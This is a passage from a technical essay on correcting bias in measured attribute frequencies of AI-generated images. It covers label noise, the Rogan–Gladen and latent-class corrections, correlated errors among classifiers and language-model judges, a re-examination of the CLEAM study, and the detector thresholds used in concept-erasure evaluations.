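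That formula is too optimistic here. About four times in five, the 215 unflagged images would contain no example of the concept, and the estimate would average 0.9%. If they contained one, it would add 0.44 points. Even if they contained none, the rate among unflagged images could still be as high as about 1.4%, or 1.3% of all outputs. To bring that limit below 0.5% of all outputs, the evaluator would have to label about 570 unflagged images and find the concept in none of them. With the 215 flagged images, the total would be about 785 labels, roughly half the number needed for a simple random sample.

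## When the true label is itself uncertain

All the corrections so far estimate how often a reference label applies, and that label is usually a human judgement. The right label isn't always clear. A person in a portrait either wears glasses or doesn't, so a wrong label is simply a mistake, but a smile comes in degrees, so someone has to decide how much of one counts. If a microphone covers the person's mouth, nobody can tell from the picture whether the mouth is open.

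CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 celebrity portraits with 40 yes-or-no labels each, has all three problems. Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022), in *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, had two people independently label 1,000 of its images. The two labelers disagreed about glasses on 3 images, all showing glasses pushed up onto the head. They disagreed about smiling on 141 images and about high cheekbones on 512, which is no better than random guessing. When the researchers later cleaned the labels for open mouths, they marked 797 images as "information not visible".

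### Wrong labels for clear attributes

An attribute can be easy to judge and still have bad labels. The two annotators disagreed about whether the mouth was slightly open on only 17 of the 1,000 images. Yet when Wu and colleagues checked CelebA's published labels against a consensus of two people, they found that about 21% of the "closed" labels were wrong, compared with 1.6% of the "open" labels. In a subset of 10,136 images, 48.6% have the "open" label. If the same error rates apply there, the true share is about 58.5%, so the published labels alone understate it by about ten points.

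Label errors also distort the classifier's measured error rates. Sherwin (2022), in *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications*, derives the effect for medical tests whose errors are independent of the reference's errors. In terms of the surgeon images, the result is

measured sensitivity = v × sensitivity + (1 − v) × (1 − specificity),

where v is the share of images labelled "woman" that really show women. A similar formula gives the measured specificity.

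Suppose raters mislabel 5% of women and 5% of men. For the surgeon classifier, which flags 22% of the images when 20% show women, the Rogan–Gladen correction then gives these results:

| Calibration images | Label errors | Measured sensitivity | Measured specificity | Corrected share of women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any mix | None | 90% | 95% | 20% |
| Half women | Independent of the classifier's | 85.8% | 90.8% | 16.7% |
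| Half women | On images the classifier also gets wrong | 95% | 100% | 23.2% |
| Random sample of the surgeons | Independent of the classifier's | 75.2% | 93.9% | 23% |

With a random sample of the outputs, the correction gives the share that the raters would report for all the images, even if the raters and the classifier make the same mistakes. Here that share is 0.95 × 20% + 0.05 × 80%, or 23%. The measured error rates, however, can be very misleading. In an example from *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* (Foody, 2023), the true frequency is 10% and the reference labels are 90% accurate. A classifier with 80% sensitivity appears to have a sensitivity of 50% if its errors are independent of the labels' errors, and 94% if the two sets of errors tend to coincide. The Rogan–Gladen correction gives 18% in both cases.

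With a balanced calibration set and independent errors, the corrected share of 16.7% matches neither the true share nor the share the raters would report. The problem is worse for rare attributes. If an erased concept remains in 1% of images, correcting the detector's count of 5.85% with a balanced set that has the same label errors would give −4.4%. Using a random sample would give 5.9%, but most of that would be false alarms by the raters.

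An evaluator who knows the raters' error rates can correct the labels before using them, if the raters' errors are independent of the classifier's. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives the equations for a language-model judge. But the result depends heavily on the assumed rates. In one of Sherwin's examples, a test's measured sensitivity of 76% rises to 91% if the reference has 90% sensitivity and 85% specificity, but only to 85% if those rates are 75% and 90%.

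In *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, Chew and Williams (2026) study a design in which two people label a random sample of items and an expert rechecks some of them. The expert is more likely to recheck items on which the two disagree, and the method weights the rechecked items to allow for this. Items on which they agree must also have some chance of a recheck, because both people can make the same mistake. In tests, the method's typical error was 10% to 17% lower than when the researchers used only the expert's labels. Chew and Williams define the true label of a subjective item as the one the expert review would assign.

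### Several imperfect raters

Latent-class methods estimate the error rates of several raters without treating any of them as correct. The raters can be people, classifiers or both. The true class is "latent", or hidden, and the methods infer it from the pattern of agreement among the raters.

Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the error rates of diagnostic tests*, use two tests and two populations with different disease frequencies. An image auditor could run two classifiers on pictures from a surgeon prompt and a nurse prompt. For each prompt, an image can be flagged by both classifiers, only the first, only the second, or neither. The four shares sum to one, so each prompt provides three independent numbers. The six numbers are just enough to find six unknowns: two sensitivities, two specificities and two true frequencies. For example, the share that both classifiers flag is

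sensitivity₁ × sensitivity₂ × p + (1 − specificity₁) × (1 − specificity₂) × (1 − p).

*Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* lists the method's three assumptions: the true frequencies differ between the populations, each test has the same error rates in both, and the tests' errors are independent within each true class. An auditor can easily meet the first by choosing prompts that produce the attribute at different frequencies, but a classifier may violate the second by making more mistakes on masked surgeons than on nurses.

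With three raters, one population is enough, because the eight possible patterns of answers provide seven independent numbers for seven unknowns. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a method with patient records in mind that handles any number of classes. The method can start by provisionally treating the majority answer as true. It estimates each rater's confusion matrix from those answers, then uses the matrices to recalculate the probability that each possible label is the true one, giving more weight to raters who seem more accurate. It repeats these steps until the estimates settle.

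*Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data* (2024) applied Hui and Walter's method to two classifiers that predict whether people in the Adult data earn more than $50,000, using women and men as the two populations. The interval for men contained their true share of high earners, and the interval for women missed theirs by only 0.7 percentage points. But none of the intervals for the classifiers' error rates contained the true value, although the researchers trained the two classifiers on different columns of the data.

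### Why classifiers make the same mistakes

Latent-class methods treat agreement as evidence of accuracy, so their estimates are wrong when classifiers share mistakes. Suppose two classifiers make exactly the same mistakes as the surgeon classifier, while a human rater independently recognises 95% of women and 95% of men. In the best-fitting solution, both classifiers are perfect, the true frequency is 22% (the uncorrected count), and the rater recognises only 79% of women. This solution fits the data exactly, so the evaluator would have no sign that it is wrong. Torrance (1994), in *Latent Class Analysis of Diagnostic Tests*, simulated less extreme cases, in which the two dependent tests also looked more accurate than they were, and the independent test less accurate.

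Errors can be independent if the tests work in different ways. *Accuracy of p53 Codon 72 Polymorphism Status Determined by Multiple Laboratory Methods* found no convincing evidence of correlated errors between laboratory methods for identifying a gene variant. Image classifiers are less likely to make independent errors, because many learn from the same data. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) found that two networks with different designs but the same training images make more similar mistakes than two networks with the same design but very different training images. Changing the labels may not help much. In *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (2023), classifiers made similar judgements even when they had learned from different sets of labels.

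Researchers often express the overlap in raters' errors as an equivalent number of independent raters. With n raters and an average correlation ρ between their errors, this number is n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ). In *Hidden Clones*, Bugaud (2026) found that 17 vision-language models answering questions about images were equivalent to only 2.5 to 3.6 independent raters.

Better models can share even more of their mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges of which of two texts was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Together, the three provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges.

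The method of Dawid and Skene doesn't solve this problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, compared nine language models' labels for how pairs of sentences relate with the majority view of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. A majority vote of the models gave the right label for 72.0% of the items, compared with about 94% for independent judges with the same error rates. Across four data sets, neither Dawid and Skene's method nor weighting the votes by accuracy closed more than 11% of this gap.

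Hard images can make classifiers' errors dependent even when the classifiers have nothing else in common. Suppose two classifiers each miss 1% of the women in the easier half of the images and 19% in the harder half. Each misses 10% of women overall, so if their errors were independent across all images, both would miss the same woman 1% of the time. If their errors are independent only within each half, both miss her 1.8% of the time. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* describes the same problem in medicine, where every test may be better at detecting severe disease than mild disease.

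More complex models allow for dependence, but the evaluator has to choose its form. *Latent Class Analysis*, on tests for the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, warns that the data can rarely distinguish two common forms with ten or fewer tests, even though they lead to substantially different estimates. Still, simulations in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* support earlier findings that a latent-class model that wrongly assumes independence is much better than treating an imperfect test as always right.

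Adding dissimilar raters helps more than adding similar ones. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies, but only 0.07 between a leading model and a small open one. An image auditor could combine people with classifiers trained on different datasets, and check the result against a small set of expert labels.

### Attributes that come in degrees

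For attributes such as smiling, many images may score close to the classifier's threshold, so a small shift in the scores can change the count substantially.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, using generators that take no prompt. They trained diffusion models on CelebA and on DeepFashion, a collection of clothing pictures, then generated 10,000 images at a time. They labelled these images and real ones held back from training with the same classifier, and compared each attribute's apparent frequency in the two sets. For clear-cut attributes, such as glasses or denim, the average difference was 0.71 percentage points on CelebA and 0.98 on DeepFashion. For graded attributes, such as smiling or loose fit, it was 3.25 and 4.73 points.

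They explain the larger differences by the density of images at the cut-off. If every score rises by a small amount δ, the flagged share rises by about

density at the cut-off × δ.

Suppose all scores rise by 0.3. If there are 10% of images per unit of score near the cut-off, the flagged share rises by 3 percentage points. If there are only 0.5%, as might happen with glasses, it rises by 0.15 points.

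This result is partly built into the comparison between the two groups, because Zhang and colleagues noticed that attributes with large differences had many images near the cut-off, then used that density to define which attributes were graded. The density also depends on the classifier, so blond hair, bangs and stubble were clear-cut with one and graded with another. "Mouth slightly open" counted as graded, even though Wu and colleagues' annotators nearly always agreed on it. The classifier may have given many faces middling scores because so many of its training labels were wrong, not because the attribute is a matter of degree.

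Rarity may also explain part of the pattern. Of the 14 clear-cut CelebA attributes, 13 occur in fewer than 16% of the images in Wu and colleagues' subset, so their shares have less room to change. The less common value of each attribute has an average share of about 10% for the clear-cut attributes and 29% for the graded ones. If a generator changed all these shares by the same proportion, the graded attributes would change about 2.8 times as much as the clear-cut ones. The observed ratio on CelebA is 4.6, so rarity could account for much of the difference but probably not all of it.

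Leather and square necklines both count as clear-cut attributes, but on DeepFashion the classifier recognised none of the examples in its validation test, which seems to have included only about two of each. A classifier that can't recognise an attribute won't detect a change in how often it appears.

### Whether the generator changed the attribute

The density explanation accounts for the size of a difference but not its cause. The classifier's scores would rise if a generator made every face smile a little more, or if it added a texture that the classifier mistakes for a smile. The formula gives the same result in both cases, but the true frequency changes only in the first.

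BigGAN, an older type of image generator, and a smaller diffusion model both differed more from the real images than the large diffusion model did, with the same classifier and cut-offs. Their outputs must therefore have differed from the large model's in some way. A real change in the attributes could explain this, but Zhang and colleagues describe these images as "washed out", which could also have confused the classifier.

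A second classifier with a different design found similar differences. This is weak evidence that the attributes changed, because both classifiers learned from the same CelebA labels and could share their mistakes. The comparison with real images adds some uncertainty, since the held-back portraits show different celebrities from the training set. With 1,000 people in the held-back set, the share of men could easily differ between the held-back and generated images by more than a percentage point, even if the generator copied its training data perfectly.

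Nobody labelled the generated images by hand, so the study doesn't show how much of the difference is real. To find out, people could label random samples of real and generated images without knowing which were which. For an attribute with a frequency of about 30%, they would need roughly 3,100 images of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 3.25 percentage points.

### Reporting a range over cut-offs

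An evaluator can make the choice of cut-off visible by reporting the frequency at several of them. Suppose raters grade the smiles in pictures from two models:

| Cut-off | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| At least a slight smile | 70% | 62% |
| At least a clear smile | 45% | 47% |
| A broad smile | 15% | 24% |

Model A produces more smiling faces than model B under a loose definition but fewer under a strict one. An evaluator who reported only clear smiles would miss this, because the models are almost the same at that cut-off. If one model were ahead at every cut-off, the ranking would not depend on the definition. The share of people smiling in model A's pictures also ranges from 15% to 70% in the table, depending on the definition, so a figure of 45% means little unless the evaluator defines a smile.

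The cut-offs for what counts as a smile should be defined by how strong the smile looks to people. Moving the classifier's threshold instead changes its error rates, so part of any change in the count may be classifier error. If raters record the degree of each smile, the evaluator can use the same labels to correct the classifier's count at every cut-off.

Comparing real and generated images at a range of classifier thresholds is still useful. If all the scores had risen slightly, the difference in the share of images flagged would be largest at thresholds where scores are most concentrated and would shrink towards both ends of the scale. If the generator had instead replaced some broadly smiling people with unsmiling ones, the difference would be about the same at every threshold between the two groups' scores. Human labels would still be needed to show whether a rise in scores reflected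 a real change in the faces.

### Images that cannot settle the label

Some images don't contain enough information for any rater to choose a label. Suppose raters look at 200 pictures of surgeons and see 36 women, 134 men and 30 people whose masks and caps hide too much of the face. The share who look like women is between 18% and 33%, depending on how the hidden faces would be labelled. Dropping those 30 pictures gives 21%, but this assumes women are equally common among the hidden and visible faces. A generated picture may have no face behind the mask, so the evaluator should report "cannot tell" as a separate category.

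Gender identity is never visible in an image. Two people labelled 1,000 CelebA portraits for Wu and colleagues and disagreed about "male" on only 23 of them. This agreement shows that they perceived gender consistently, but they could still have been wrong about how each person identified. A researcher could ask the people in the photographs, but a synthetic face has no gender identity, so the evaluator can only estimate how many faces raters would describe as women under stated instructions. If those instructions offer only "man" and "woman", raters have to choose one even for androgynous faces.

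Reducing several reasonable answers to one reference label can lose information. Suppose 60 of 100 raters would label each face in a set as a woman's. The majority label makes the set 100% women, while the average rater would label 60% of the faces as women's. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. Using a single label also affects which classifier seems best. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) studies language-model judges on items with more than one correct rating. The judge chosen by standard validation performed 34% worse than the one chosen by a method that allowed for several correct ratings.

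## Demographic frequencies in generated images

To test a correction on generated images, researchers need to know how often the attribute actually appears in them, so people have to label the images first. Teo and colleagues did this for faces in 2023, in what appears to be the first direct test of its kind. They collected about 9,000 images each from StyleGAN2 and StyleSwin, and about 2,000 from Stable Diffusion. StyleGAN2 and StyleSwin are generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older type of generator that turns random numbers into a picture in a single pass. Both work without a prompt and were trained on CelebA-HQ, a high-quality version of the CelebA portraits.

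Four workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, labelled each image, and the majority answer became the reference label. They labelled gender and black hair in the GAN faces, and only gender in the Stable Diffusion images. All four agreed on 97% of the GAN images and 99% of the Stable Diffusion images.

The researchers then counted the images as in an ordinary audit. They drew 30 batches of 400 labelled images, ran a classifier on each batch and averaged the resulting shares. Four networks trained for the task classified the GAN faces, and CLIP classified those from Stable Diffusion.

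### Raw and corrected counts

According to the human labels, 64.2% of the StyleGAN2 faces are women. The best of the four networks, ResNet-18, is right about 97% of the time but counted only 61.0%. The last column of the table applies the Rogan–Gladen correction to the published counts and error rates:

| Classifier | Sensitivity (women) | Specificity (men) | Raw count | Corrected, published | Corrected, recomputed |
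|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 94.7% | 98.3% | 61.0% | 63.8% | 63.8% |
| MobileNetV2 | 93.8% | 97.5% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 63.7% |
| ResNet-34 | 93.2% | 97.6% | 59.6% | 63.4% | 63.0% |
| VGG-16 | 80.1% | 91.9% | 53.2% | 63.6% | 62.6% |

Teo and colleagues express each error as a percentage of the true share. For the two GANs and two attributes, the raw counts were off by 5% to 17%, or 3.2 to 11.0 percentage points. For Stable Diffusion, the errors ranged from 1.5% to 9.1%, or 0.8 to 1.7 points. Points are easier to compare because the same gap in points is a larger percentage error when the true share is small.

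A classifier's accuracy was a poor guide to the error in its count. For hair colour, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 both averaged about 88% accuracy over the two classes. On StyleGAN2 faces, ResNet-18's count was 4.4 points too low and ResNet-34's was 7.7 points too low, because ResNet-34 made more of its mistakes on the larger class.

The counts were too low because classifier errors pull a lopsided share towards the middle. Teo and Cheung had already called this a "pinching effect" in *Measuring Fairness in Generative Models* (2021). They used samples of real CelebA photographs in place of a generator's output, and looked for a fairness score that classifier errors would distort less. All five scores they tried were off by about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1 with two groups, and by 0.12 to 0.20 on average with 16 groups. Choosing a different score could reduce the distortion but not remove it, because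 every score used the same biased shares.

The 2023 study instead corrects the shares with Classifier Error-Aware Measurement (CLEAM), which uses the classifier's accuracy on each class. When the images being counted are of women, those accuracies are sensitivity and specificity, and CLEAM's formula is the Rogan–Gladen correction. ResNet-18 classified 61.0% of the images as women, with a sensitivity of 0.947 and a specificity of 0.983, so the corrected share is (0.610 + 0.983 − 1) / (0.947 + 0.983 − 1), or 63.8%.

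### Entries that do not follow from the published rates

The GAN results include 16 corrected estimates, one for each combination of generator, attribute and classifier. Ten of them match the values calculated from the published rates to within rounding. The other six differ by 0.3 to 1.0 points. Averaging over batches can't explain these differences, because the correction formula is linear, so correcting the average gives the same result as averaging the corrections.

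These discrepancies hardly affect the main result. The raw counts are off by 5.8 points on average. The corrected counts are off by 0.6 points on average with either the published or the recomputed figures. The largest recomputed error is 1.6 points, for VGG-16 on StyleGAN2.

For Stable Diffusion, none of the four published corrections follows from the stated rates, which are 99.8% for women and 97.5% for men on CelebA-HQ portraits. Teo and colleagues also measured CLIP's rates on the generated images themselves, so the table shows the correction with both sets:

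| Prompt ending | Human labels | CLIP's count | Corrected, published | Recomputed, portrait rates | Recomputed, generated-image rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "an individual" | 18.6% | 20.3% | 18.7% | 18.3% | 18.7% |
| "one person" | 22.6% | 24.1% | 23.0% | 22.2% | 22.6% |
| "a human being" | 26.2% | 27.7% | 26.3% | 25.9% | 25.5% |
| "a person" | 54.8% | 55.6% | 54.8% | 54.6% | 54.8% |

The generated-image rates reproduce only two of the four published values. With the portrait rates, the correction still reduces the error on every prompt, and the average error falls from 1.4 to 0.3 percentage points. The paper's most striking result is a drop in relative error from 9.14% to 0.05% for the prompt "an individual", but the 0.05% is wrong. The published shares of 18.7% and 18.6% imply an error of 0.5%, and the recomputed share implies 1.7%.

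### Intervals that are too narrow

CLEAM calculates its interval by applying the correction to both ends of the ordinary confidence interval around the raw count. It treats the classifier's error rates as exactly known, which Teo and colleagues justify by assuming a large validation set. If ResNet-18's error rates had been estimated from 1,000 women and 1,000 men, including the uncertainty in those rates would widen the margin for the StyleGAN2 faces from about 0.9 to 1.4 percentage points.

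The published 95% intervals contain the human-labelled share in 11 of the 16 GAN cases, when about 15 would be expected. Centring the intervals on the recomputed estimates raises the count to 13. The cases share images and classifiers, so this is only a rough check.

The batches also reuse images, which makes the intervals too narrow for estimating the generator's frequency and not just that of the labelled images. Thirty batches of 400 make 12,000 draws for each prompt. If the 2,000 Stable Diffusion images were divided evenly among the prompts, each prompt would have 500 images, and each image would be drawn about 24 times. The interval for "an individual" runs from 18.2% to 19.2%, but even with perfect labels, 500 images would leave a margin of error of 3.4 percentage points in estimating the generator's true frequency for that prompt.

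### Fairness gains smaller than the error

Teo and colleagues compare the errors in raw counts with the improvements claimed for methods that make generators fairer. One such method, importance weighting, had a reported relative improvement of 2.35% for gender, and two later methods had reported improvements of 0.32% and 0.75% over importance weighting. All three are smaller than 4.98%, the smallest error in the raw GAN counts, so the researchers conclude that these improvements may not be reliable.

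But each gain is the difference between two models' frequencies, measured with the same classifier, so most of the bias cancels if the classifier's error rates are the same on both models' images.

The smallest gain is doubtful for a different reason, which is its size. It corresponds to a 0.14-point change in one group's share, from 42.43% to 42.57%. Even with a perfect classifier, an evaluator would need about two million images per model to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% level.

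The supplement includes a more useful comparison, in which Teo and colleagues trained one GAN with importance weighting and one without:

| Attribute | Larger group, unweighted | Larger group, weighted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, raw count | 72.7% | 68.0% | 4.7 points |
| Gender, corrected | 73.8% | 69.0% | 4.8 points |
| Hair colour, raw count | 72.9% | 71.6% | 1.3 points |
| Hair colour, corrected | 80.3% | 78.5% | 1.8 points |

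The correction shows that both GANs are much more skewed in hair colour than the raw counts suggest, but importance weighting reduces the skew in both the raw and corrected estimates. Teo and colleagues cite the gap between the corrected intervals as evidence that the method works, although the raw intervals do not overlap either. Nobody labelled these images by hand. If the classifier recognised the larger hair group 1.6 points less often in the weighted GAN's images, that alone would produce the 1.3-point raw difference.

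### Error rates on real and generated faces

CLEAM uses classifier error rates measured on real photographs. Teo and colleagues measured sensitivity and specificity for four classifiers, two attributes and two GANs, and no rate differed by more than two percentage points between real and generated faces. ResNet-18, for example, correctly classified 94.7% of real women and 94.0% of women generated by StyleGAN2. For men, the rates were 98.3% and 98.4%.

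Some of the accuracy rates for generated images are inconsistent with the published counts. VGG-16's published accuracy on StyleGAN2 faces is 81.5% for women and 92.2% for men. With 64.2% women, it should have classified 55.1% of the faces as women, but the published figure is 53.2%. For ResNet-18 on StyleSwin faces, the rates imply 64.0%, but the published figure is 62.0%. The rates may come from a different subset of the images, or some of the figures may be wrong. Either way, the match may be off by a percentage point or two.

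The corrected counts are better evidence because they do not use the error rates measured on generated images. Correcting with error rates measured on photographs reduced the average error from 5.8 points to 0.6, which could not have happened if the classifiers had behaved very differently on the GANs' faces.

But these GANs are a favourable case. They were trained to imitate CelebA-HQ, and the photographs used to train and validate the classifiers came from the same collection. The generated images and the photographs are therefore both close-up portraits with similar framing and lighting.

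Two tests go slightly further. In the first, 57.0% of the images from a diffusion model trained on FFHQ, another collection of face photographs, showed women. CLIP counted 58.5%, and correcting this with CLIP's error rates on CelebA-HQ gives 57.6% (the published figure is 57.1%). The second test uses Stable Diffusion, a general-purpose model, but its prompts again ask for portrait-like images. The researchers also converted all of these images to greyscale before classifying them, because the model produced both colour and black-and-white pictures.

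CLIP's specificity on the Stable Diffusion images was 97% or 98% for each prompt, close to the 97.5% on portraits. These figures come from balanced subsets. If each prompt had about 500 images, the subset for "an individual" could contain only about 93 women and 93 men. Three mistakes on 93 men would be compatible with a true specificity from about 91% to 99%. A one-point error in specificity changes that prompt's corrected share by 0.8 points.

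An audit of occupations is further from these conditions. Its images may show whole scenes, masks, unusual expressions or painted styles, and the large difference in DeepFace's accuracy between "happy" and "unhappy" women suggests that such features can greatly affect accuracy. Teo and colleagues warn that a poorly matched validation set could make the correction inaccurate. They tested only attributes with two classes. The supplement gives equations for three, but the study does not test them on race or age groups.

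### The comparison with BBSE

Teo and colleagues report that CLEAM is far more accurate than BBSE, the label-shift method of Lipton and colleagues. Using ResNet-18 as the classifier, they estimate the share of women in the StyleGAN2 images at 62.1% with BBSE and 63.8% with CLEAM. The two estimates should be identical, because with two classes and yes-or-no labels BBSE solves the same equation as Rogan–Gladen.

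The published rates confirm this. The validation images were half women, so BBSE's class weights must satisfy

0.4735 × w₁ + 0.0085 × w₀ = 0.610

0.0265 × w₁ + 0.4915 × w₀ = 0.390

The solution is about 1.275 for women and 0.725 for men. Multiplying the first weight by one half gives 63.8%, the same as CLEAM.

According to the supplement, the researchers computed BBSE's weights and then used them in CLEAM's formula in place of the classifier's accuracies. BBSE does not work that way, since its weights are ratios of class shares. Taken literally, the substitution would give (0.610 − 1 + 0.725) / (1.275 + 0.725 − 1), or 33.5%, so the published 62.1%, which is not BBSE's estimate in any case, must come from some other calculation.

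Teo and colleagues suggest that BBSE did worse because it corrects only for label shift, while CLEAM corrects errors whatever their cause. But both methods use the same two error rates and fail in the same way if those rates are wrong for the generated images.

Retraining the classifier with BBSE's weights left the raw count almost unchanged at 60.9%. In another experiment, temperature scaling, a common way to adjust a classifier's probabilities, did not change the count because it changes how confident the classifier is but not which label it chooses. Both comparisons are fair and show that a better-calibrated classifier can still give a biased count.

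### What later audits correct

Most later work still counts labels directly. *Equalized Generative Treatment* (Vérine, Pinot and Le Bronnec, 2026) cites the 2023 study but does not use its correction. It treats a gender classifier as an "oracle" that gives the true group of every generated face, and discards images until the groups have the desired shares.

Classifier errors also affect this kind of selection. For example, an equal mix of flagged and unflagged surgeons would contain only about 42% women. Vérine and colleagues mainly study whether a generator draws both groups equally well, and misclassified faces would make that comparison less accurate too.

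*Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), a survey, describes three kinds of automated audit. Some use a pretrained classifier such as CLIP, some compare numerical representations of images and prompts, and some ask a vision-language model questions about each image. *BiasIG* (2026) asks a small vision-language model, fine-tuned on FairFace's labelled photographs, about sex, race and age, then uses the answers to calculate each group's share of the images for each prompt. The researchers check the model's labels against human experts, but measuring accuracy does not by itself remove the bias that labelling errors introduce into the shares.

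Mucher and colleagues classify images from three generators by race, using prompts that mention places, occupations or surnames, with 50 variants of each. They find that Imagen 4 Fast overrepresents people classified as white more than Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo or Flux Schnell does. As with the GANs, classifier errors could make such a skew look smaller than it is.

The same audit measures skin tone from the colours in the image and finds lighter, more uniform tones for Imagen 4 Fast. This supports the comparison without relying on the race labels, although lighting can affect the measured colours.

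### Human checks and changes of labeller

A human check is more useful if it covers each generator separately. *GRADE* (Rassin, Slobodkin and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4o to label attributes in 720,000 images from 12 generators, and compared 1,800 of its answers about the shapes of cakes with human judgements. GPT-4o's answers matched the human judgements for 88% of the images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, 91.2% from FLUX.1-dev and 99.5% from SDXL-Turbo.

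With about 600 images per generator, the gap between 88% and 99.5% is much too large to be chance. GPT-4o's error rates for each shape may differ between generators, or one generator may draw mostly easy shapes, which would also produce high agreement. The evaluator needs a confusion matrix for each generator to distinguish these explanations.

*GRADE* measures how evenly a generator spreads its images over an attribute's possible values, from 0 for a single value to 1 for an even spread. The score is very sensitive to labelling mistakes when it is near zero. If every cookie were round and the labeller called 5% of them square, shape would score 0.29 instead of 0, assuming round and square were the only possible values.

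*DefaultShift* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares slow image generators with faster replacements. Its main labeller is a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The ranking of the replacements stayed stable when the analysis was repeated with other labellers. Changing the labeller can reveal that a result depends on one model's mistakes, but not that it depends on mistakes the labellers share.

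They also simulated a labeller that is less accurate on the replacement's images than on the original's. Their measure of change is roughly the share of images that would have to move to another category for the two models to match. When the labeller's error rate was ten points higher on the replacement's images, it created a false change of 0.064 on average. That is larger than the 0.054 change in object colour for the fast model LCM, but much smaller than the 0.254 for SDXL-Turbo, another fast model.

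In an audit of 300 human-labelled images, the labeller's accuracy on colours was 2.6 points lower for LCM than for the original model, with an interval from 5.4 points higher to 10.6 points lower. The labeller's errors could therefore produce a false change as large as LCM's. Measuring the change directly from human labels gives some evidence that it is real. The estimate was 0.10 in this audit and 0.05 in a larger one, but only the first estimate's interval excludes zero.

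The same paper includes a small demographic study of 32 occupations, with 64 images per prompt. SDXL-Turbo appeared to amplify gender bias by 0.070 on the paper's scale, relative to the original model, while LCM did not. The human audits covered colours and backgrounds, not gender or skin tone, so the classifier's error rates for this result are unknown.

### Discarded images

Most of these audits drop images that the labeller can't classify. *BiasIG* asks the labeller again and discards the image if the answer is still "unknown". *DefaultShift* leaves unclear images out of the shares but reports their number. Rassin and colleagues drop images labelled "none of the above", which made up 115 of 1,000 images they checked. In 92 of the 115, the generator had failed to draw the requested object. Their shares therefore describe only the images in which the generator followed the prompt.

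Leaving out unclear images makes a labeller look more accurate. In the larger human audit for *DefaultShift*, the labeller was right about 90% of the clear cases but only 77% of all images. Leaving them out can also change the comparison between models. Yin and colleagues measured LCM's background change as 0.028 without the unclear images, but 0.115 when they treated "unclear" as a separate category. Backgrounds were unclear in 12.5% of the original model's images and 7.3% of LCM's, so some of the larger figure reflects a change in how often the labeller could identify the background.

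The CLEAM dataset leaves out images that most workers called unidentifiable, about 3% of those from the GANs and 1% from Stable Diffusion. Teo and colleagues found that the classifiers classified these more or less at random, and argue that the effect is insignificant. For StyleGAN2, the share of women among all images could be from 62.3% to 65.3%, depending on how one counts the missing 3%. That range is small compared with the errors in the raw counts but larger than most of the errors left after correction.

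The bias is worse if the labeller answers "unclear" more often for one group. Suppose a generator produces 50% women, and a labeller that otherwise makes no mistakes answers "unclear" for 10% of women and 2% of men. Of the remaining images, 47.9% show women. Error rates measured only on those remaining images would be zero, so correcting with them would leave the figure unchanged.

An auditor can avoid this by keeping every image in the total and counting "unclear" as "not flagged" in both the audit and the calibration set. The labeller then flags 45% of the images, with 90% sensitivity and 100% specificity, so the Rogan–Gladen correction gives 50%.

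## Measuring whether a concept has been erased

To test an edited model, researchers count how many of its images a detector still flags. For nudity, they usually use NudeNet, which detects exposed body parts and gives each a confidence score. Q16, which is built on CLIP, detects inappropriate images in general, so researchers also use it for violence. For objects, they often use ResNet-50, a network trained on ImageNet photographs. Some use CLIP directly, with captions such as "nude" and "properly dressed".

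### Thresholds and body parts

NudeNet flags an image when its confidence that a body part is present passes a threshold chosen by the evaluator. Jain, Shibuya and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression*, use a threshold of 0.45. Kil, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, use 0.8 for NudeNet because they find too many false alarms at lower thresholds, and 0.7 for Q16.

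The list of body parts counted as nudity also varies. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models*, count six, including a man's bare chest. The main nudity test of Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VisualErase*, excludes male chests, so a shirtless man counts as nudity only in the first paper.

These choices make it hard to compare results across papers. Three of the papers ran Stable Diffusion 1.4 on MMA-Diffusion, a set of prompts designed to produce nudity, before and after editing it with ESD:

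| Paper | NudeNet threshold | Flagged, unedited model | Flagged, after ESD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | 0.45 | 95.7% | 12.7% |
| Xiang and colleagues | 0.45 | 70.9% | 13.1% |
| Kil and colleagues | 0.8 | 87.1% | 64.6% |

A higher threshold can only reduce the number of flags on a given set of images, so the threshold can't explain why the paper with the highest one reports about five times as many flags after ESD as the other two. The papers probably used different versions or settings of ESD. The papers in the first two rows also differ by 25 points for the unedited model, although both used a threshold of 0.45. A reader who compared one method's rate from one paper with a rival method's rate from another could easily rank the methods wrongly.

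### Error rates of the usual detectors

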